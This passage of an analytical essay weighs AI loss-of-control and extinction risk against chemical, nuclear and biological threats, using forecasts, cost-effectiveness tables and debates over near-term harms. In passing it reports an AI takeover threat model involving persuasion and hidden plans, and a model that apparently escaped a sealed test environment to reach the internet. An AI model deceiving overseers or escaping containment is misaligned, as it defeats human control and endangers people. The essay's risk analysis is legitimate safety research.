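In 2025, Vermeer's team at RAND asked the narrower question of whether an AI system that tried to kill everyone could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining three means of extinction that an AI might use.

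- **Nuclear weapons** would probably fail. The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone, irradiate all the farmland or raise as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens** were a plausible threat. A combination of them might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave habitable places near the poles. Far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but only if industry produced hundreds of millions of tonnes.

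The last case is, in a sense, a chemical route to extinction, but on a far larger scale than a chemical attack. It would need more than a thousand times the total amount of chemical weapons that governments have declared under the treaty banning them, which is about 72,000 tonnes.

The RAND team also concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed.

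A critic replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI system already in control could order some people to kill others, and would have no deadline. This weakens the argument that isolated communities would survive, because the system could search for them for centuries. The RAND study counted only complete extinction, so it would have classed permanent disempowerment or a collapse without recovery as survival. Its results therefore don't set an upper limit on existential risk.

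### From catastrophe to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a rough comparison of domains because participants forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). A catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

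Dividing the second probability by the first gives the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. The last column converts that share into an existential weight for the average catastrophe in each domain, assuming that F is 72 billion and that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people.

| Domain | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
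| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 7.2 |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% | 4.8 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% | 8.5 |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
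| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% | 2.0 |

For all causes together, the ratio was 11% among superforecasters and 30% among experts. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was far more likely to lead to human extinction than a nuclear one. They disagreed most about engineered pathogens, which deserve less extra weight than nuclear weapons by the superforecasters' figures but more than AI by the experts' figures. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that only seven biological experts answered the final survey, so the experts' ratio for pathogens is uncertain.

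These ratios compare the median answers to two different questions, so they may not match any one forecaster's beliefs. They also leave out permanent disempowerment. A takeover that killed nobody would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction, so the AI rows could badly understate the existential share.

Low probabilities are hard to elicit as well. One reader of the results pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed either side's views.

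However, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, five hundred times the stipulated chance of loss of control. If a chemical attack happened once a decade, about one attack in 2,000 would have to lead to extinction to match that annual risk. At the 1 in 50,000 estimated for the chain through nuclear war, loss of control would remain much more likely to cause extinction.

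In the 2026 survey, the typical expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no matching figures for extinction, but if the 2022 ratios of extinction to catastrophe for AI still held, rapid progress would imply an extinction risk of roughly 2%. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar forecast from users of the prediction site Metaculus. In March 2026, they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points.

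Surveys that set a lower threshold for catastrophe can't be used to estimate a ratio. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. The 2026 panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid progress.

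### Ordinary bioterrorism against extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made an early attempt to compare bounded and existential outcomes within a single domain. Their $250 billion programme, which Thorstad reworked, would fund better health systems for a century. They assumed it would prevent a fifth of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would try to defeat medical defences.

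They calculated the cost of saving a year of life by dividing $250 billion by the product of the expected number of attacks in a century, the years of life lost in each, and the share of the risk removed. They estimate from history that the worst ordinary attacks, which they call disasters, happen about once a century and kill 10,000 to 100,000 people.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" uses three methods to estimate the risk of human extinction, which has no precedent. The first is a 2008 survey of conference participants, who put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones. The second takes estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be existential. The third starts from the pattern in past wars and terrorist attacks, where each tenfold increase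 in deaths makes an event about a third as likely, and extends it to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people.

The published figures include 1.6 million years of future lives. The middle column below shows the same calculation with only the 7 billion people alive at the time, each losing 50 years of life.

| What the money prevents | Cost per year of life, present people only | Cost per year of life, future included |
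|---|---|---|
| Disasters | $250,000 to $2.5 million | About the same |
| Extinction, by survey | $3,600 to $140,000 | 13 cents to $5 |
| Extinction, by pandemic research | $890,000 to $45 million | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, by past attacks | $510,000 to $1.4 million | $18 to $50 |

Under the survey's probabilities, preventing extinction is more cost-effective even for someone who ignores the future. Under the pandemic-research method, it is more cost-effective only if the future is counted. Under the third method, the two options are nearly equal when the future is ignored, and counting it favors preventing extinction.

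Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran a similar check by discounting later benefits, and concluded that preventing extinction still beats preventing small attacks. This conclusion is right for attacks that kill up to a thousand people, but doubtful for disasters under the second method, where a 5% discount rate gives a cost of $330,000 to $16 million.

The comparison also leaves out disasters of intermediate size. In the report behind the second method, an escaped influenza virus is expected to kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If better health systems prevented a fifth of those deaths, saving a year of life would cost between about $390 and $390,000, without counting people not yet born. For someone who cares mainly about the living, the strongest rival to extinction as a priority is therefore a pandemic from which humanity could recover, which would be far deadlier than any attack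 in the historical record.

The third method is also weak because it takes a pattern from chemical and biological attacks together and extends it to 5 billion deaths, which makes sense only for a weapon that can spread by itself. A chemical attacker would run out of material long before killing that many people. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the study as an example of inflated estimates, for reasons about background risk that he explains elsewhere. But background risk reduces only the value of future lives, and under the survey's probabilities, preventing extinction is cheaper than preventing disasters even if future lives are given no value.

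### Giving weight to outcomes instead of domains

All these comparisons depend on q, the chance that an event in a domain ends in existential catastrophe, and q varies as much within domains as between them. Anthrax and a contagious engineered virus are both biological weapons, but only the virus could directly cause extinction. A developer who treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one domain, as the EU's Code of Practice does, should not apply the virus's weight to the whole group. An assessor also should not multiply every loss-of-control incident by ten, since people could recover from most of the milder ones.

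Indirect routes can also lead an assessor to count the same catastrophe more than once. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. They gave war 23%, AI 10% and biological weapons 2.2%, and had no entry for chemical weapons. An AI-designed pathogen released during a world war would count under all three. This overlap does no harm in a list of forecasts, but in a ranking the same lost future would be counted in full for three domains. An assessor therefore has to divide that loss between them according to how much removing each one would lower the risk.

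## Does putting existential outcomes first lead to neglect of measurable, nearer harms?

An assessor who has decided how much weight to give existential outcomes, and how to divide the lost future between risk domains, still has a limited number of staff. Anyone assigned to loss of control cannot work on chemical weapons, or on harms that already happen every day, such as fraud and deepfake pornography.

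Critics of giving existential outcomes extra weight have at least four complaints. Talk of extinction may crowd out other subjects. Nobody can check the probabilities, so people could use a ranking that depends on them to justify anything. A small and uniform group sets the priorities, while other people suffer the harms it neglects. And if the future is valuable enough, any sacrifice in the present seems justified. An assessor can accept one of these complaints and reject the rest.

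### Does talk of extinction crowd out other subjects?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They believed that most signatories thought runaway AI would require an unforeseeable scientific advance, whereas existing systems were already hurting people and governments could act on that at once. They also expected that people misusing AI could do any given kind of damage long before a rogue system could. And they distrusted the company heads, whose proposed rules for future systems would have strengthened their own position.

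The argument that nearer harms are more urgent has weakened, because some AI researchers now claim that extinction could also be near. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years.

Their posts started a public argument that ran into November. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, since investors put in billions more each time. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But he cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about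 extinction may be a smokescreen for present dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists and politicians have let the industry set the terms of debate. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was milder, telling Mills (2026) in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse but also need to talk about jobs, schools and health care.

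These are causal claims, and none of the three critics offers a test of them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier version of the complaint premise by premise. They found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew in the money, and faster development then made more people afraid. They accept that company heads who lobby for self-regulation can distract politicians from present harms, but point out that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not from a neutral party.

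Some of their political evidence is now out of date. They noted that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk in 2024, and that an executive order by President Biden covered bias and fraud. Newsom has since signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But the revocation is hard to attribute to concern about extinction, because the order also dealt with the most dangerous capabilities.

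*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, gives the usual reply in its title. This is plausible for public concern, since someone who starts to distrust AI companies over one danger may come to distrust them over another, but less so for a testing team. Suppose a regulator has one team, and frightening headlines lead it to move the team from chemical weapons to loss of control. In the stipulated example, if loss of control has a weight of 10, the team goes from preventing 80 units of loss a year to preventing 8, because tests for loss of control are immature. At a weight of 100, the two assignments are equal. The complaint that existential risks draw attention away from nearer harms is therefore strongest against people who set budgets by the size of a danger without considering how much loss the work would prevent.

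### Can anyone check the probabilities?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes the most detailed case that the evidence can't support this kind of ranking. Cremer and Kemp study what they call the techno-utopian approach, the tradition founded by Bostrom that defines existential risk by the value of a technologically advanced future. They argue that expected-value calculations work badly when probabilities are low and information is poor, as is the case for every existential risk. An estimate such as Ord's one in six looks scientific to a lay reader, but nobody knows how to test it.

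They also think the method favours the dangers people know least about. Researchers have a great deal of data on climate change, which limits the scenarios they can propose. They have very little on superintelligent AI, so they can't rule out a scenario in which it kills everyone. An assessor who looks for the one hazard that could destroy humanity may therefore rank dangers by how freely people can imagine them.

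The 2026 dispute shows how much the ranking depends on the probability assigned to loss of control. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, which gives 84 million expected deaths a year, about 100,000 times the stipulated figure. Anyone who accepts that estimate can ignore the lost future and still rank loss of control far ahead of chemical weapons. Ball says the number seems "plucked out of thin air", and Marcus doubts that anyone has explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. Both are disputing the probability, so giving the future no value wouldn't settle their disagreement with Hubinger.

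Defenders reply that leaving out a risk because nobody can measure it amounts to setting its probability at zero. The arithmetic partly supports them. At a weight of 10, the chemical attack ranks first only if the yearly chance of losing control is below 1 in 100 million. Someone who drops loss of control from the list for lack of evidence is acting as if they knew the chance was that low, with no better evidence than Hubinger has for his 10%.

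Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a further reason to distrust very small numbers. An expert's calculated probability of a disaster is reliable only if the underlying argument is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 2 in 10 million, twice the original estimate.

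A large estimate is harder to bring down in this way. If there is a 90% chance that Hubinger's reasoning is worthless and the true risk is nil, 8.4 million expected deaths a year remain. At a weight of 1, the chance that he is right would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for loss of control to rank level with the chemical attack. This also worries the critics, because anybody could get the same result by announcing a 10% chance of some invented danger. Under the defenders' reply, every danger has a probability above zero, and people can imagine any number of dangers.

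An assessor needs some way to decide which unmeasured dangers deserve work. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a paper on estimating existential risks, opens with Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others do. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of doomsday, suggests the opposite rule. The two are compatible if the low bar applies to investigating a danger and the high one to asking others to make sacrifices because of it. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold of plausibility. They accept that some speculation is unavoidable but object to letting it determine how risks are ranked.

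Loss of control can meet a threshold of that kind because people can observe some of the steps that would lead to it. Coxon pointed to an OpenAI model that got out of a sealed test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face. This is thin support for a prediction of extinction, as Ball thought, because the engineers could have switched the model off. But it is evidence about one of the steps, and nobody has evidence of that kind for an invented danger.

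Evidence is also a problem for the bounded domain, because the stipulated chemical attack is deadlier than any on record. A standard of evidence strict enough to exclude loss of control might also exclude the attack, leaving mainly fraud, bias and other harms that people can already count.

### Who sets the priorities, and who pays?

Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survive among those who now want to build such systems. They say the resulting products harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They would prefer researchers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks.

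Cremer and Kemp make a narrower point about who does the ranking. Most centres that study existential risk are in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, highlights one cryptocurrency investor's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes using technology to enhance human beings, 90% were men. The locations and funding are easy to verify, but the survey is old and did not cover people who assess AI risks, so it is weak evidence about today's testing teams.

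Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unusual view can still be right, but they worry about relying on one group's values when nobody knows which values are correct. The history that Gebru and Torres describe also doesn't settle whether extinction is worse than its death toll. Schell and Scheffler concluded that it is worse, without any interest in improving the species, and most American and Chinese respondents to a survey by Coleman and colleagues thought extinction would be bad.

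The complaint that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms is harder to answer. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' focus on extinction minimises future suffering while ignoring present suffering, citing political misinformation in Kenya as an example. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

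The formula can account for fairness by giving extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. Suppose their deaths count double, and that half the world's population and all the victims of the chemical attack are badly off. The attack's yearly loss rises from 800 to 1,600. Loss of control kills everyone, so its loss rises only to 1,200. The chemical domain then ranks first, but a future loss of 4 billion, which is an existential weight of 1.5, is enough to restore the tie. Concern for the worst off therefore changes the ranking for someone who gives the future little or no value, but hardly matters to someone who accepts Sagan's figure.

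The same method would raise present harms in the ranking more than it raises chemical weapons, because fraud and biased software hurt disadvantaged people every day. An assessor who measures only deaths will miss most of this harm.

### What could a valuable enough future excuse?

Cremer and Kemp quote a passage in which Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk is worth more than an ordinary good such as saving a billion lives. They fear that people could use this idea to justify surveillance, repression and war. Shulman and Thornley also object that the lost-future argument goes too far, but their objection was about taxes and bunkers.

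How much harm the argument would justify depends on which version is used. For each version, the table shows how many deaths a year would be worth accepting to remove the 1 in 10 million yearly risk of losing control, for someone willing to trade lives at all.

| Version of the argument | Weight (w) | Deaths a year worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deaths of people now alive count | 1 | 800 |
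| Extinction also ruins the projects of the living | Up to 2 | Up to 1,600 |
| The future counts, at the British Treasury's rate of pure time preference | 3.5 | 2,800 |
| The future counts, but extinction risk stays at 20% per century | 6 | 4,800 |
| Sagan's 500 trillion future people count fully | 62,500 | 50 million |
| Bostrom's conservative 10,000 trillion count fully | 1.25 million | 1 billion |
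| The future has infinite value | Infinite | Any number |

Unlike the first four versions, the last three can justify extraordinary measures. All three assume that the value of future lives adds up without limit and that humanity will probably be safe for a very long time once it survives the present danger. Someone who rejects either assumption can give extinction extra weight without having to justify an atrocity.

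Large present risks have a similar effect, however, even at a weight of 1, where extinction counts only for its death toll. Superforecasters estimate the risk from AI at about 1 in 20,000 a year, so removing it would be worth 400,000 deaths a year. The neglect of nearer harms therefore comes as much from the willingness to trade lives as from the value placed on the future.

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though they agree that five deaths are worse than one. Similarly, someone could give extinction an enormous weight and still hold that nobody may kill, torture or imprison the innocent to prevent it. That rule addresses the fear of atrocities but does little to prevent the neglect of nearer harms. Closing a chemical testing programme kills nobody directly, so a rule against doing harm would usually permit it, and a calculation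 using Sagan's weight for extinction would favour it.

Bostrom's early work comes close to recommending that we neglect nearer harms. In the passages that Cremer and Kemp discuss, he warns against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and on his definition these would include work on most disasters that humanity could recover from. His definition also counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would then be in the same category as extinction, and building dangerous machines could look like a duty. Ord's version is milder, since he would spend something on large recoverable disasters because they make existential ones more likely. Cremer and Kemp think he still separates the two too neatly.

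Cremer and Kemp's second worry is that the threat of extinction would give governments an even better excuse than past fears did to take emergency powers and then keep them. Fear of nuclear war gave American presidents sole authority to launch an attack and greatly increased military secrecy. This worry doesn't depend on anyone following the arithmetic.

The history is sound, but the example from 2001 counts against the argument. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people, fewer than the hypothetical chemical attack would kill. Governments evidently don't need an existential threat to expand surveillance, and they could justify it just as well with a ranking that puts chemical terrorism at the top.

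An assessor who counts permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome also has a reason to oppose such powers. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system would remove the 1 in 10 million yearly risk of extinction but add an equal risk of a permanent tyranny that destroys the whole future. The system would prevent 800 expected deaths a year, and the size of F would make no difference because the overall risk of losing the future would stay the same. If the system added slightly more risk of tyranny than the extinction risk it removed, a very large F would count heavily against it.

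### Effects on opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present dangers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines with short summaries about one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits), except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

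The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
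| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harm is the only result that fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In every group of that study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them.

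This is good evidence against the idea that one frightening article pushes other concerns out of a reader's mind. But participants answered straight after a single exposure, and months of headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also give both kinds of harm the top score, whereas a regulator has to choose which one a testing team works on. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

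It is also somewhat unclear how far warnings of extinction had reached the public. Trippenbach and colleagues, mostly from advocacy and communications groups, concluded in November 2025 that such warnings had not produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months later, Hubinger's post had 37 million views, but the view count doesn't show whether readers acted on it.

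### Effects on money and testing

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on it in 2019. In 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is donating more than twice as much as the year before. Two other large funders, Macroscopic and Longview, have roughly tripled their donations, and the OpenAI Foundation is about to start donating. Some of the new money is explicitly for work on catastrophic risks. Manifund lists a call, opened in September, for founders of new safety organisations that target them.

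Growth in one budget doesn't show that another shrank. According to the bulletin, nearly all the big funders have been in the field for years, and few newly converted donors have joined them. If so, the extra money has probably come more from their reserves or other causes they support, such as global health, than from organisations that work on bias or privacy. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for AI ethics organisations continued as concern about extinction grew. The sums are also small beside commercial investment. Marcus thinks people worried about doom may have raised close to a billion dollars in all, while investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023 alone.

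In tests of AI models, by contrast, the neglected harms include some existential ones, because developers test what they know how to test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) matched the questions in widely used benchmarks to the risks in the European Code of Practice and found little coverage of loss of control. OpenAI's measurability criterion similarly reduces coverage of several autonomy risks.

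Chemical weapons are a documented case of neglect, but Anthropic's reasons for testing biological risks instead did not include the loss of humanity's future. A risk can go untested because another would kill more people, even if extinction is given no extra weight. Competition among existential risks may matter as much as competition between existential and ordinary harms. MacAskill estimates that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times the resources of work on concentrated power, which is a larger gap than any known between existential and ordinary harms.

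None of these figures can show what would have happened otherwise. To find out, someone would have to follow the same funders and laboratories over several years and record what they cut when they spent more on existential risk.

### Should there be a line at all?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think it is a mistake to treat catastrophic harm as a separate subject. They define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They contrast this with a common definition that covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. That narrower definition automatically excludes a project on present harms, however much good it would do.

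They point out that the same research often bears on both existential and nearer harms. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them, and methods for understanding a model's internal workings apply to either problem. Safety techniques are also much easier to test on systems that already exist. And a narrow definition of safety lets companies talk about safety while they resist rules on the harm their products do now.

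Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that conferences accept both kinds of work, laboratories merge their ethics and safety teams, and funders support projects that never mention extinction. These proposals are sensible, but they don't tell an assessor how to rank risks. In the research community they recommend, projects compete on how much harm they would prevent, so someone still has to decide whether the lost future counts as harm. If existential outcomes were given a weight of 62,500, that community would put nearly all its effort into existential risk, just like the one they criticise. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher than other work in a fair comparison. On the stipulated figures, this is true at a weight of 10 but not at any weight above 100.

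*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse, so reducing it now would also protect the future. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, considers the fear that AI will help someone build a virus that kills everyone. He argues that the virus is the direct hazard, and that without AI someone would probably build it a little later. Anyone who takes that seriously should want better public health institutions and laws that discourage making such viruses by any means. Those measures would also save lives in ordinary epidemics.

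The escape at OpenAI is a practical example. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that the company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a route to the internet. She considers the escape a failure of ordinary security, while Coxon considers it a warning about extinction. Both would want properly sealed test environments, which would protect outside companies today and make a later loss of control less likely.

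Shared work like this has a drawback if it does each job less well than a specialised project would. A shared project might, for example, be 60% as effective against chemical attacks as chemical testing, and 60% as effective against loss of control as loss-of-control testing.

| Weight (w) | Chemical testing | Loss-of-control testing | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 8 | 53 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
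| 1,000 | 80 | 800 | 528 |

The shared project is the best choice for weights between about 67 and 150, and never the worst. At 50% effectiveness, it would never beat the better of the two specialised projects. Some work also serves only one purpose. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which helps people who use AI now but may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

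## What rule should turn these judgements into a ranking?

The rules an assessor could adopt are easier to compare with a third domain added to the stipulated example. Suppose that loss of control, an engineered pandemic and a chemical attack each cause 800 expected deaths a year. Their yearly chances of ending in an existential catastrophe are 1 in 10 million for loss of control, 1 in 100 million for the pandemic and 1 in 10 billion for the chemical attack. All the expected deaths from loss of control come from extinction. For the pandemic, 720 of the 800 come from outbreaks that humanity survives. For the chemical attack, nearly all come from attacks that humanity survives.

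Each domain's yearly loss is 800 plus the product of its chance of existential catastrophe and the future loss, F. The two values of F below come from Thorstad's simple model, one assuming an extinction risk of 20% per century and the other 0.1%. The last row shows loss of control if the assessor's probability is ten times too high.

| Domain | Yearly loss, F = 40 billion | Yearly loss, F = 9.99 trillion |
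|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 4,800 | 999,800 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1,200 | 100,700 |
| Chemical attack | 804 | 1,799 |
| Loss of control, corrected for the error | 480 | 99,980 |

If F is 40 billion, extinction has a weight of 6, and correcting the error moves loss of control from first place to last. If F is 9.99 trillion, the weight is about 1,250, and the same correction leaves loss of control level with the pandemic and far above the chemical attack. Errors of this size are common. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

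With the larger weight, more than half of the chemical attack's 1,799 comes from a 1 in 10 billion chance of existential catastrophe, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were 1 in 10 million, the chemical attack would tie with loss of control. So ordinary errors in the probabilities can overturn a ranking that uses a modest weight, while a huge weight makes the ranking depend on tiny probabilities.

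### Strict priority

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An assessor who followed it would rank the three domains only by their probability of existential catastrophe. The assessor wouldn't need to estimate F, and when F is very large, the ranking would nearly always match the one from the full calculation. But the rule ignores deaths in disasters that fall short of existential catastrophe. If chemical attacks killed a thousand times as many people, they would still come last unless the extra deaths made an existential catastrophe more likely.

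In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which maxipok recommends the worse option. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a surviving, free humanity has a future worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. MacAskill and Assadi divide this loss of 4 into an "existential impact" of +1, from the better chance of survival, and a "trajectory impact" of −5, from the lower value of the future if humanity survives. Maxipok counts only the +1, so it recommends the government.

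The rule would do little harm if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, since avoiding the worthless ones would then be the main way to improve the future. Bostrom suggested that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator could want almost anything, and could learn what is morally valuable without caring about it. Several groups might also divide up the universe's resources and use some well and some badly.

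One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post based on the essay, replied that most lasting changes that matter would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. This makes maxipok more plausible, but the ranking then depends heavily on where the definition sets its threshold. If the threshold is a 90% loss, preventing a regime that would destroy 91% of the future's value gets absolute priority, while preventing one that would destroy 89% gets none.

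### A fixed weight

An assessor who uses a fixed weight adds the same amount, F, whenever humanity would lose its whole future, and a share of F when it would lose only part. The ranking then depends on death tolls and the probabilities of existential catastrophe, and changes with new evidence about either.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends this kind of calculation by arguing that, over a long series of decisions, anyone but the most risk-averse would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the highest expected value. The argument works well for road safety or vaccines, where luck evens out over many decisions. It is less reassuring about extinction, because an assessor who made a thousand decisions, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of saving humanity, would still have a 99.99% chance of never saving it.

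A larger fixed weight also lets the ranking withstand larger errors in the probabilities. With a weight of 6, loss of control still ranks above the chemical attack if the probability of loss of control has been overestimated by a factor of almost 6, and with a weight of 100 that factor can be about 90. An assessor who thinks the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 100 should therefore not treat a ranking based on a weight of 6 as settled.

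### A capped weight

A cap lets the weight rise with F only up to a limit, so speculation about a settled galaxy can no longer change the order. If the limit is 100, the three totals are 80,000 for loss of control, 8,720 for the pandemic and 879 for the chemical attack. Correcting the tenfold error reduces the total for loss of control to 8,000, which is slightly below the pandemic's but nine times the chemical attack's.

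The best argument for a cap is that value itself may have an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of that future for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that intuition is right, the best possible future can't be a thousand times better than the one described.

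In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) share Parfit's doubt that the badness of suffering has a similar limit. An assessor might therefore cap the weight for extinction but not for a future full of suffering.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

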